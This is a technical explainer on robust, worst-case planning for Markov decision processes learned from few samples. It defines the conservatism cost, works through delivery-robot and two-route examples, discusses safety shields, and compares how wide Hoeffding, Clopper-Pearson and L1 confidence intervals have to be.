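# The reward lost to worst-case planning when safety models are learned from few samples

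## Planning safely with a model learned from data

Worst-case planning, or robust planning, is a family of methods for agents that know their environment only from data. The planner works out which models of the environment are compatible with the observations, then looks for the plan that does best under the least favourable of them. If the real environment is among these models, the agent will do at least as well as the planner computed. But when observations are few, the least favourable model can be far from the truth, and the agent then earns less reward than it safely could. Sometimes the planner finds no plan that it can certify as safe. The reward lost in this way is called the conservatism cost.

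### Markov decision processes and safety limits

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual way to describe such an environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for that move. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

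Suppose a delivery robot at a depot can carry a parcel along one of two routes. The short route takes one step but passes an open stairwell, so the robot arrives with probability 0.95 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.05. The long route takes five steps through a corridor with no stairs and always succeeds. A delivery earns a reward of 10, a fall earns nothing, and either one ends the run.

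A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may be random, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The standard score for a policy is its expected discounted reward, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, denotes by $R(\pi,P)$. If $r_t$ is the reward that the agent receives at step $t$, counting from zero, then

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\bigr],$$

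where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the runs that the policy $\pi$ and the transition probabilities $P$ can produce, each weighted by its probability.

The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, the short route is worth $0.95\times 10=9.5$, and the long route, whose reward arrives on the fifth step, is worth $10\times 0.9^4\approx 6.56$.

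If the planner knows the probabilities, it can find the best policy by solving the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\, v(s')\bigr].$$

Here $v(s)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$ onwards. The equation defines $v$ in terms of itself, but value iteration can solve it. Value iteration starts with $v=0$ everywhere, computes the right-hand side for every state, puts the results back in, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to the only solution.

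So far, a robot that falls down the stairs loses only the delivery. Safety is therefore usually added as a separate constraint. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) formulates the problem as earning as much reward as possible while keeping the probability of violating a safety requirement at or below a limit $p$. The paper writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, and covers only requirements whose violations always show up after finitely many steps, such as "never fall down the stairs". If the robot's limit is $p=0.1$, the short route is acceptable because its true fall probability is 0.05.

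### Randomness and ignorance

The planner has only a record of trial runs, not the true fall probability of 0.05, so it faces two kinds of uncertainty. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a car. If the same force is applied to the car twice, it will not reach exactly the same speed, because of many small effects that nobody can realistically measure. This randomness in the world is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the car's mass is fixed, but it may be known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, and weighing the car on a better scale would narrow that range.

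An MDP learned from data involves two kinds of uncertainty. Outcomes are random, as the transition probabilities describe, and the planner doesn't know those probabilities exactly. More data reduces only the second kind. After ten thousand trial runs, the planner would know the robot's fall probability quite precisely, but the robot would still fall in about one run out of twenty.

Bayesian methods treat the planner's ignorance as randomness too, by putting a probability distribution over the possible masses or fall rates. Badings and colleagues object that, without information about how likely the different masses are, there is no logical justification for reasoning about them in probabilities. The planner then has only a range of 950 to 1,050 kg. Worst-case planning works with such ranges directly.

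### Why a point estimate is risky

The simplest way to learn a model from trial runs is to treat the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. This gives a point estimate, a single MDP that the planner can solve with standard methods.

Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can compound because a policy's value involves products of these probabilities over many steps. Grand-Clément points out that a policy that performs well under the estimated probabilities may therefore not perform well under others, even close ones. Badings and colleagues describe optimal policies as usually highly sensitive to small changes in the probabilities.

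The other danger comes from choosing among estimates. Suppose that the building has ten short routes, each with a true fall probability of 5%, and that the robot has tried each of them 20 times. A given route shows no falls with probability $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$, so the chance that at least one of the ten shows no falls is about 99%. A planner that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities will almost certainly pick such a route and predict a reward of 10, when the true expected reward is 9.5. Each route's estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the route with the highest estimated reward favours estimates that came out too high.

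Estimation error can matter more for safety than for rewards, where it may be only a small disappointment. A route with a true fall probability of 15% exceeds the robot's limit of 10%, but in 20 trials the robot will fall at most twice about 40% of the time. A planner that relies on the point estimate will then treat the route as safe.

### The agent and the adversary

A more careful planner keeps every set of transition probabilities that is plausible given the data. This collection is the uncertainty set, $\mathcal{P}$. An MDP that has an uncertainty set in place of exact probabilities is a robust MDP, and solving it means finding

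$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P),$$

the policy whose worst case is best. (In full generality one needs a supremum and an infimum here, but the idea is the same.)

Researchers commonly describe this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary, often called "nature", then picks the transition probabilities from $\mathcal{P}$ that hurt that policy most. The game is zero-sum because whatever the agent gains, the adversary loses. The adversary is just a convenient way to describe the minimum, and nothing in the building is working against the robot. In Grand-Clément's basic version, the agent can react to events as they unfold, but the adversary must choose one set of probabilities and keep it.

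Suppose the true probabilities lie in $\mathcal{P}$, an event called coverage. Then the true reward of the chosen policy is one of the values over which the planner took the minimum, so it cannot be lower than that minimum, which is the policy's certified value. The certificate therefore holds with at least the probability of coverage. If the planner builds $\mathcal{P}$ so that coverage has probability 95%, the certificate holds with probability at least 95%. The certificate is still valid when $\mathcal{P}$ is huge, but it is less useful.

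To compute the policy, the planner needs a version of the Bellman equation with the adversary in it. When the adversary can choose separately for each state-action pair (an assumption with the name rectangularity), the robust Bellman equation is

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{q\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\, v(s')\bigr].$$

$s$, $a$, $s'$, $r$ and $\gamma$ are defined as before. $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ is the part of the uncertainty set for action $a$ in state $s$. Each member $q$ is a probability distribution over next states, and $q(s')$ is the probability of landing in $s'$. The agent chooses $a$ in the outer maximum, and the adversary chooses $q$ in the inner minimum, so $v(s)$ is now the most that the agent can guarantee from $s$ onwards. Value iteration still works, and the errors still shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ per sweep, but each sweep now includes a small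 minimisation for every state and action.

That minimisation must keep the probabilities summing to one. Badings and colleagues illustrate this with an action that has two possible outcomes, the first with a probability in the interval [0.5, 0.8] and the second in [0.2, 0.4]. If the agent wants the first outcome, its worst-case probability is 0.6 rather than 0.5, because the second outcome's probability can be no larger than 0.4.

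Suppose the robot has tried the short route 20 times and fallen once. A standard 95% confidence interval for the fall probability runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The robust planner assumes the worst case, 25%, which gives the short route a value of $0.75\times 10=7.5$. The long route has no uncertainty and is worth 6.56, so the planner still takes the short route. However, it can guarantee only 7.5 from a route whose true value is 9.5. The caution loses no actual reward here because the choice of route is the same, but this changes once the violation limit applies.

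### Where the idea comes from

The rule of judging each option by its worst outcome is older than reinforcement learning. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it between 1939 and 1950 as the maximin rule, for decisions in which the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. MDPs emerged in the same period from operations research problems such as managing an inventory over time. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, which are in effect MDPs with two players.

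Grand-Clément credits Satia and Lave (1973) with the first paper on robust MDPs. Their adversary chose separately for each state-action pair, and they noticed the resemblance to Shapley's games. In 1997, Givan, Leach and Dean studied the same kind of model as interval MDPs, where each transition probability lies between a lower and an upper bound. Computer scientists who verify software and hardware had meanwhile developed similar models. Suilen, Badings and colleagues trace that work back to interval Markov chains, which have interval probabilities but no choice of action, in their 2024 survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

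The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, set out the model behind the robust Bellman equation above and gave algorithms for several shapes of uncertainty set. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended it to an adversary that chooses once per state, for all actions together. They also showed that some such restriction matters because, with an arbitrary uncertainty set, the best policy may have to depend on the whole history of the run. Suilen and colleagues observe that much of the theory comes from AI and operations research, while the more mature software comes from formal verification.

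### Shields

Robust planning as described so far produces a finished policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent is still improving its policy by trial and error, and ordinary algorithms let it try any action, including harmful ones. A shield sits between the agent and the environment and restricts the agent to actions compatible with the safety requirement. Within those limits, the agent is free to pursue reward.

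A shield needs a model of the transition probabilities as well as a list of forbidden states, because an action can lead to a violation by chance. When the robot walks past the stairs, for example, it may slip and fall down them. To judge an action, the shield has to work out how probable a violation is afterwards, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The model only has to cover the dynamics that affect safety, such as how often the robot slips near the stairwell, and can leave out the rest, such as how many parcels will arrive tomorrow. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that most existing shields assume knowledge of these safety-relevant dynamics, and that people seldom have it in practice.

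*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple design. The shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead and allows an action if the best available continuation stays safe with at least a threshold probability. If no action passes, it allows those that come close to the safest one. With an interval MDP the same test has two versions. A robust shield uses the worst probabilities in the intervals and an optimistic shield uses the best. After the robot's 20 trials, and with a threshold of 90%, the robust shield sees a 75% chance of a safe passage by the short route and blocks it. The optimistic one sees 99.9% and lets the robot through. (A test like this, repeated at every state, doesn't by itself limit the risk over a whole run, which is why Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a shield that keeps track of a budget of allowed risk.)

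Their experiments suggest that the choice of model matters. They compared shields computed from point estimates with robust shields, which are computed from uncertainty sets, on two variants each of three simulated environments (media streaming, a gridworld with bombs, and Pacman), using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The point-estimate shields often earned high rewards, but with small to moderate samples they frequently failed to meet the required safety probability. The robust shields met this requirement wherever they could be constructed, but they earned less with small samples. In one environment, the uncertainty sets were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The safety rates are rough because each comes from only 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three random seeds.

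The robot example shows the same loss on a small scale. The short route has a 5% fall probability, which is below the 10% limit, but after one fall in 20 trials the planner must allow for a probability as high as 25%. If the robot must always use the same route, it has to take the long one, and earns 6.56 instead of 9.5. If it may choose at random, it can take the short route in 40% of runs, which keeps the worst-case fall probability at 10%, and earn about 7.7. After ten falls in 200 trials, the interval runs from roughly 2% to 9%, so the short route meets the limit and the loss disappears, even though the true risk is unchanged.

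## What the conservatism cost is and how to measure it

The delivery robot lost reward because its planner had seen too few trials. To put a number on such a loss, one has to decide which policy to compare the robust policy with, and in which model to score the two. The conservatism cost, $C(n)$, scores both in the true model $M$, and its reference is the best policy that is safe there:

$$C(n)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{safe}}(M)} R(\pi,M)\;-\;R(\hat\pi_n,M).$$

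Here $\hat\pi_n$ is the policy that the robust planner computes from $n$ observed transitions per state-action pair, and $R(\pi,M)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in $M$. The set $\Pi_{\text{safe}}(M)$ contains every policy that violates the safety requirement in $M$ with probability at most $p$. Worst-case values affect $C(n)$ only through the planner's choice of $\hat\pi_n$.

If coverage holds, the robust policy is safe in $M$, so $C(n)$ cannot be negative. If the true model lies outside the uncertainty set, the robust policy may break the limit and collect more reward than any safe policy, which can make $C(n)$ negative. A negative $C(n)$ is therefore a sign that the guarantee has failed. $C(n)$ also depends on which transitions the planner observed, so a single value for a given sample size has to be an average over many data sets.

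Computing $C(n)$ requires knowing $M$, so in practice it is done on a benchmark. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also trained an agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities. That agent's reward approximates the first term of the formula, and subtracting the reward of an agent with a robust shield gives an estimate of $C(n)$. The estimate is rough because both agents learned by trial and error, so the difference also includes the effects of whatever they failed to learn.

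Outside a benchmark, the planner can still bound the loss. Badings and colleagues describe optimistic planning, which uses the best model in the uncertainty set instead of the worst. If the set contains $M$, no safe policy earns more in $M$ than the optimistic optimum, and the robust policy earns at least its certified value. $C(n)$ is therefore at most the optimistic optimum minus the certified value.

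### A worked example with two routes

Suppose that a robot can again choose between two routes. The short route gives a reward of 1, whether or not the robot crashes, and has a true crash probability of 0.02. The long route gives a reward of 0.6 and never leads to a crash. The planner is given all of this except the short route's crash probability. The violation limit is $p=0.05$, so the best safe policy always takes the short route and earns 1. $C(n)$ is therefore 1 minus whatever the robust policy earns.

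The planner uses $u$, the upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval for the crash probability. (The next section explains how to compute such intervals.) If none of the trials crashed, $u$ is the crash probability at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing no crashes. After ten trials without a crash, $(1-u)^{10}=0.025$, so $u\approx 0.31$.

Two obvious rules use this number. Under a ban, the robot stays off the short route until $u$ is at most $p$. Under a mixing rule, it takes the short route with probability $\min(1,\,p/u)$. The worst-case crash probability is then at most $(p/u)\times u=p$, and the expected reward is $0.6+0.4\times\min(1,\,p/u)$. The table applies both rules to four records. In the last three, the observed crash rate exactly equals the true rate of 2%.

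| Crashes / trials | Upper limit $u$ | Reward with ban | $C(n)$ with ban | Short-route probability when mixing | Reward when mixing | $C(n)$ when mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 0.3085 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.162 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| 2 / 100 | 0.0704 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.710 | 0.884 | 0.116 |
| 4 / 200 | 0.0504 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 6 / 300 | 0.0430 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

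The row for 200 trials shows how abrupt a ban is. The upper limit exceeds $p$ by only 0.0004, yet the robot still loses the full 0.40, while mixing loses almost nothing. Whether the ban ends also depends on luck. After 300 trials, it ends only if the robot has crashed seven times or fewer, which happens in about 75% of data sets. In the other 25% the robot still loses 0.40, so the ban's average loss at $n=300$ is about 0.10, even though the record in the table leads to no loss.

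When the robot mixes routes after ten clean trials, it crashes in only about 0.3% of runs ($0.162\times 0.02$), although the limit allows 5%. This margin looks wasteful once the true crash probability is known to be 0.02, but ten clean trials would still occur about 35% of the time if it were 0.10 ($0.9^{10}\approx 0.349$). The point estimate would then be zero, and a planner that relied on it would always choose the short route, at twice the permitted risk. With the mixing rule, the crash probability would be about 1.6%.

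The point estimate can also be too cautious. If the true crash probability is 0.02, the robot crashes at least once in ten trials about 18% of the time. The estimate is then 10% or more, and a planner that banned routes based on their point estimates would also give up the short route.

### Other quantities that go by the same name

Researchers call a method "conservative" for several reasons, and only some of them involve lost reward. One is that a policy's certified value is lower than its true value. This gap does not by itself reduce the agent's reward, because the agent collects the true reward. In the depot example, the planner could guarantee only 7.5 from a route worth 9.5, but the robot took that route anyway.

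*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), a paper on uncertainty sets that go beyond rectangularity, reports that one policy has a worst-case value of 94.40 over one uncertainty set and 91.74 over another. The second estimate is more conservative, but the policy's true reward is the same whichever set is used. Switching to the policy with the best worst case over the second set raised the worst-case value only from 91.74 to 91.90.

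The certificate does limit the loss under certain conditions. Write $\underline{R}(\pi)$ for the certified value of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ for the best safe policy in $M$. Suppose that the planner picks the highest certified value among the policies that pass its safety test, and that $\pi^*$ passes. Under coverage,

$$R(\hat\pi_n,M)\;\ge\;\underline{R}(\hat\pi_n)\;\ge\;\underline{R}(\pi^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad C(n)\;\le\;R(\pi^*,M)-\underline{R}(\pi^*).$$

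The loss can therefore be large only when the certificate for $\pi^*$ is loose, and even then it may be small. This bound applies only if $\pi^*$ passes the safety test. In the two-route example, the rewards are known exactly, so certified and true reward are equal, yet the robot still loses 0.335 after ten trials.

This affects how to read claims of progress. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), which uses "ambiguity set" to mean an uncertainty set, reports much tighter "safe return estimates", so the planner can guarantee a higher return. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, claim better solutions with the same robustness guarantees, but these lower $C(n)$ only if they also earn more in the true model.

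#### The price of robustness

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced the "price of robustness" in a 2004 paper of that name. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the performance a robust solution loses in the nominal scenario by hedging against all the others. The nominal scenario is the one the uncertain quantities vary around, and it may not be the true one.

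The difference matters most when the environment itself changes. Suppose that the short route's crash probability is 0.02 when the floor is dry and 0.12 when it is wet, that the limit of 0.05 must hold every day, and that the robot cannot check the floor before choosing. It can then take the short route in at most 42% of runs ($0.05/0.12$) and earns about 0.77. On dry days this is 0.23 less than it could safely earn. A million more trials would give precise estimates of both crash probabilities but would not reduce this loss.

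The same max-min formula applies whether the model is unknown or actually changing, so the two cases are easy to confuse. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) presents a method that updates probability intervals as data arrive. The method can still be used when the true MDP changes over time, but its intervals no longer converge to a fixed model.

The ability to react does help against real change. In a chemical plant, engineers must settle the size of the equipment in advance but can adjust a reactor's temperature during operation. Schwientek and colleagues therefore re-optimise the adjustable settings for the nominal scenario before they assess how a robust design performs in it. A robot that could check the floor first would take the short route on every dry day and lose no reward to caution on those days.

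A planner that has only a learned model may use the model's point estimate as the nominal scenario. It can then compute the price without knowing $M$, but the result may be wrong. After ten trials without a crash, the estimated crash probability is zero and the price of the mixing rule is 0.335. If the true crash probability is 0.10, the best safe policy takes the short route in half of all runs and earns 0.8, so the mixing rule's actual conservatism cost is only 0.135.

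#### When no policy can pass

The two-route planner can always fall back on the long route, which is known to be safe. Suppose instead that its only evidence is ten crash-free trials of each route. Both upper limits are then 0.31, so every mixture of the two routes has a worst-case crash probability of 0.31 and no policy meets the 0.05 limit. $C(n)$ is undefined because there is no $\hat\pi_n$ to score. Certifying even one route takes 72 crash-free trials, the smallest number for which $1-0.025^{1/n}$ is at most 0.05.

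Sometimes the planner finds no policy, as happened to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues in one variant of Pacman. Leaving these cases out of an average makes a method look better than it is, because they are the ones where it did worst. Reporting how often they occur is more informative. If the robot stays parked in these cases, one can also count its reward as zero, so the loss is the whole reward of the best safe policy.

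### Is the best safe policy a fair comparison?

The definition compares the robust planner with one that has the true model. No planner can determine the true model exactly from ten trials, so it may seem unfair to blame robust planning for the shortfall. An alternative is to compare the robust planner with the best that any method could do with the same data and guarantee.

In the two-route example, suppose a rule assigns one policy to each possible record of ten trials and must keep the chance of choosing an unsafe policy at or below 2.5%, whatever the true crash probability is. Let $x$ be the probability that the policy assigned to a clean record takes the short route. For any true crash probability $\theta$ below 0.3085, a clean record has more than a 2.5% chance of occurring, so its policy must be safe, which means $x\theta\le 0.05$. Since $\theta$ can be arbitrarily close to 0.3085,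 $x$ can be at most $0.05/0.3085\approx 0.162$.

That is exactly what the mixing rule uses. Its loss of 0.335 after ten clean trials is therefore due to ignorance, and no rule that meets this guarantee can lose less. A ban loses 0.40, of which about 0.065 is avoidable.

Planners can also waste reward when several policies have equally good worst cases. Suppose one route yields a reward of exactly 0.6 and another yields between 0.6 and 1, depending on the model. Both guarantee 0.6, so ordinary worst-case planning ranks them equally, although the second is never worse and may be much better. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one that no other policy dominates. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the uncertainty set and better under at least one. The paper's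 motivating example is a drone flying in wind. The wind doesn't depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind can be too cautious.

Comparison with the best achievable method is therefore the better test of an algorithm. However, that benchmark is hard to compute beyond small examples, and it changes as $n$ grows because more data allow every method to do better. Measuring how much reward is lost to a lack of data requires a fixed reference, which the best safe policy in $M$ provides. The whole of $C(n)$ should not then be read as a defect of the planner.

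### Should unsafe reward count?

A planner that uses point estimates often earns more than a robust one, but the difference overstates the conservatism cost when the point-estimate planner breaks the safety limit. Suppose the true crash probability is 0.10 and all ten trials are clean. The point-estimate planner earns 1, the best safe policy earns 0.8, and the mixing rule earns 0.665. The mixing rule therefore earns 0.335 less than the point-estimate planner, but 0.2 of that was never available to a planner that respects the limit. For the point-estimate policy, the formula for $C(n)$ gives $-0.2$, which is negative because the policy gains reward by breaking the limit.

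A hard limit of 5% treats a crash probability of 5.1% like one of 50%, and limits are often round numbers chosen without much thought. An operator might accept slightly more risk for much more reward. That operator should raise $p$, or subtract a penalty for crashes from the reward, and then compare all planners on those terms. Comparing rewards earned at different levels of risk doesn't show how much reward would justify the extra risk, so a reward figure should always come with a violation rate, as in the experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

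Point-estimate policies are sometimes safe. If the true crash probability is 0.02, always taking the short route after ten clean trials is within the limit, and the mixing rule gives up 0.335 in reward that could have been earned safely. But the point-estimate policy is safe here only by luck, because the planner would have chosen it after the same ten trials even if the crash probability were 0.10.

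### The loss as an insurance premium

On another view, the word "loss" is misleading. A robust planner gives up reward in favourable models to avoid bad outcomes in unfavourable ones, and that reward is no more wasted than the insurance premium on a house that doesn't burn down.

Worst-case planning can protect against a much worse result while giving up little reward. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example in which an agent can go left or right. In the nominal model, going left is optimal, and going right, the conservative choice, gives up at most a small amount $\epsilon$ of reward. After a small change to the transition probabilities, going right is optimal and going left is worse than choosing at random.

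*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) examines how much an agent can lose by not planning for the worst case. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, no policy's value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. The paper proves that the best non-robust policy's worst-case value can be lower than the best robust policy's by a constant fraction of that maximum, so up to a constant factor, an arbitrary policy could do no worse. The proof compares only two models, so it shows that a loss this large is possible but not how often it occurs.

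*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) gives an example with real data, in which an investor uses 300 months of past returns to divide money between ten risky assets and cash. The investor wants a high expected return and a low probability of losing money. On the original data, an exact solution had at most a 2–3% lower loss probability than portfolios from the two better-performing types of uncertainty set. The gap was usually larger for the third type, which was more cautious. When the researchers changed every past return by a random amount of up to 2%, the exact solution did worse than at least one robust method at every return level tested, and the most cautious method was almost unaffected. This was a single random trial, though the researchers call the result typical.

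The insurance analogy is limited because an insurer sets a premium by estimating how likely a claim is, while worst-case planning has no such probabilities with which to judge whether the lost reward is reasonable. Suppose the crash probability was equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.10 before any trials. After ten clean trials, the chance that it is 0.10 is about 30%. Someone who wants to be nearly certain of respecting the limit will find that chance too high and accept the lost reward. But the average crash probability is only about 0.044, which is below the limit, so someone who cares about the average would take the short route every time. They disagree about whether the limit should hold with near certainty or only on average, and $C(n)$ cannot settle that question.

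The planner can also reduce the reward it loses to caution by running more trials. With the mixing rule and the records in the table, going from 10 to 100 trials raises the robot's reward by about 0.22 per run, or 219 over the next 1,000 runs. The 90 extra trials are then worth running if each one uses up less than about 2.4 in reward, including the damage from any crashes.

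## Why few samples make worst-case plans so cautious

Extra trials raise the robot's reward because they shrink the uncertainty set. The usual explanation of why plans learned from few samples are so cautious rests on four claims:

1. The uncertainty set must contain the true model with high probability.
2. With few samples, a set that does this has to be wide.
3. The adversary can pick the worst point of the set in every state at the same time.
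4. The planner chooses its policy against that joint worst case.

All four hold for the standard method, but some are easier to avoid than others. The width comes mostly from a lack of data, which no planner can overcome. Letting the adversary be at its worst everywhere at once is largely a way to simplify the computation, and a safety guarantee may not need to cover the whole model.

### Covering every transition at once

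A model has many transition probabilities, and coverage fails if even one of them lies outside its interval. If a planner estimates 10,000 probabilities and gives each its own 95% interval, up to 500 of these intervals can be expected to miss the true value. As with point estimates, the planner also tends to favor actions that errors make look safer than they are.

The standard remedy is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the probabilities of the individual errors. If the planner can accept a total error probability of $\delta$, it therefore gives each transition an allowance of

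$$\tau=\frac{\delta}{\text{number of transitions}}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 transitions, $\tau$ is 0.000005, so each interval has to hold with probability 99.9995%.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen use this construction in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot try out actions. They divide $\delta$ by the number of transitions and compute an interval for each transition's probability, so that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every interval contains the true value. They then build a shield from the worst probabilities in the intervals.

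### How wide the intervals have to be

The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a transition has probability $p$ and occurs in a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ independent trials, then

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p-p|\ge c\bigr)\le 2e^{-2nc^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\tau$ and solving for $c$ gives the half-width of the interval around $\hat p$:

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}}.$$

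For a single transition with $\tau=0.05$ and 100 samples, $c$ is about 0.14. If an outcome occurs in half of those samples, the planner must allow for any probability between about 0.36 and 0.64.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any bounded quantity, so it makes no use of the fact that a transition either happens or doesn't. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compare it with intervals designed for this case. The best known is the interval that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, often called the exact interval. Suppose that a transition occurs $k$ times in $n$ trials. The upper limit is the probability at which $k$ or fewer occurrences would have a chance of only $\tau/2$, and the lower limit is the probability at which $k$ or more would have a chance of $\tau/2$. In terms of quantiles of the beta distribution, the limits are

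$$\underline p=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\right),\qquad \overline p=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\right),$$

with $\underline p=0$ if $k=0$ and $\overline p=1$ if $k=n$. (The name "exact" is a little misleading, because for many values of $p$ the interval contains the truth more often than it has to.)

The exact 95% interval for 50 occurrences in 100 trials runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, roughly a quarter narrower than Hoeffding's. The difference is much larger for rare events. If a transition has not occurred in $n$ trials, the exact upper limit is $1-(\tau/2)^{1/n}$, or about $\ln(2/\tau)/n$ when $n$ is large. This limit shrinks as $1/n$, while Hoeffding's shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. After 100 trials without a fall, the exact method gives an upper limit of 0.036 and Hoeffding's gives 0.136.

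The table shows how both depend on the number of samples and on the number of transitions that must be covered together, with $\delta=0.05$.

| Samples $n$ | Hoeffding half-width, 1 transition | Hoeffding half-width, 10,000 transitions | Exact upper limit after no events, 1 transition | Exact upper limit after no events, 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.429 | 0.803 | 0.308 | 0.725 |
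| 100 | 0.136 | 0.254 | 0.036 | 0.121 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.080 | 0.0037 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 0.0096 | 0.018 | 0.00018 | 0.00064 |

The Hoeffding half-width less than doubles when it has to cover 10,000 transitions instead of one, because the number of transitions appears only inside a logarithm. Keeping the half-width the same takes about 3.5 times as many samples per state-action pair. Going from 10,000 transitions to 20,000 raises that requirement by only about another 5%. A large model needs many samples mainly because every state-action pair needs its own.

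The union bound is therefore not the main cause of the caution. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that it isn't needed across state-action pairs, because their samples are independent. Covering each of $k$ independent distributions with probability $(1-\delta)^{1/k}$ covers them all with probability $1-\delta$. For 10,000 distributions and $\delta=0.05$, this raises the error probability allowed for each from 0.0000050 to about 0.0000051, which makes no practical difference.

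#### Can the intervals be much narrower?

Some familiar intervals are narrower, but their coverage can fall below the stated level when samples are few. The textbook formula $\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, known as the Wald interval, has zero width if a transition never occurs in the sample. After ten trials without a fall, it would put the probability of a fall at exactly zero. Meggendorfer and colleagues reject it, along with several others that either miss the required coverage in small samples or reach it only on average over all possible values of $p$. Average coverage isn't enough for a safety guarantee, which has to hold whatever the actual value of $p$ is.

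There is also a limit to how much better statistics can help. If the true probability is 0.5, the observed frequency in 100 trials has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a frequency of 0.5 would be unsurprising whether the true probability was 0.45 or 0.55. An interval must therefore include both values to reliably contain the true probability. For rare events, the interval is narrow but can still be wide relative to the true probability. If the robot falls in one run out of 1,000, the upper limit after 100 trials without a fall is 36 times as high as the real risk.

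#### Bounding the whole distribution

Another approach estimates all the outcomes of an action together. It measures the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities, which gives a number between 0 and 2 called the L1 distance. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) uses a bound due to Weissman and co-authors. If the action has $m$ possible outcomes, and $P$ and $\hat P$ are the true and observed distributions, then

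$$\Pr\bigl(\lVert P-\hat P\rVert_1\ge\epsilon\bigr)\le(2^m-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$

If $\tau$ is now the allowance for the whole distribution, the uncertainty set contains every distribution within a distance of

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^m-2}{\tau}}$$

from the observed one. With two outcomes, this gives exactly Hoeffding's interval. With more outcomes, the term $2^m$ becomes a problem, because its logarithm grows in proportion to $m$. For 100 possible outcomes, 100 samples and $\tau=0.05$, $\epsilon$ is about 1.20, so the adversary can move up to 0.60 of the probability from good outcomes to the worst one. If the planner used separate Hoeffding intervals with the same total allowance, no single outcome could gain more than 0.20. (The adversary could still raise several bad outcomes at once, so the advantage is smaller if many outcomes are bad.)

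If any state can follow any other, $m$ is the number of states, and the samples needed for each state-action pair grow roughly in proportion to $m$. More states also mean more pairs to sample, so Petrik and Russell conclude that the whole data set must grow about quadratically with the number of states.

#### Looking at the data more than once

All these intervals assume that the number of samples was fixed in advance. But a planner may collect some data, compute a plan, and collect more if the guarantee isn't good enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that most methods of this kind use the full error allowance again in every round, which is like repeating an experiment until the result looks right. They prove that if a standard interval, such as Hoeffding's or the exact one,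 is recomputed after every sample, then for some transition probabilities it is certain to miss the true value eventually.

A planner that will check the data at most ten times can avoid the problem by dividing $\tau$ by ten. For one transition with $\delta=0.05$, this makes the Hoeffding interval about 27% wider. The set needed for a valid guarantee is therefore even wider than the table shows, and some published guarantees are weaker than they appear.

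### Transitions that never appeared in the data

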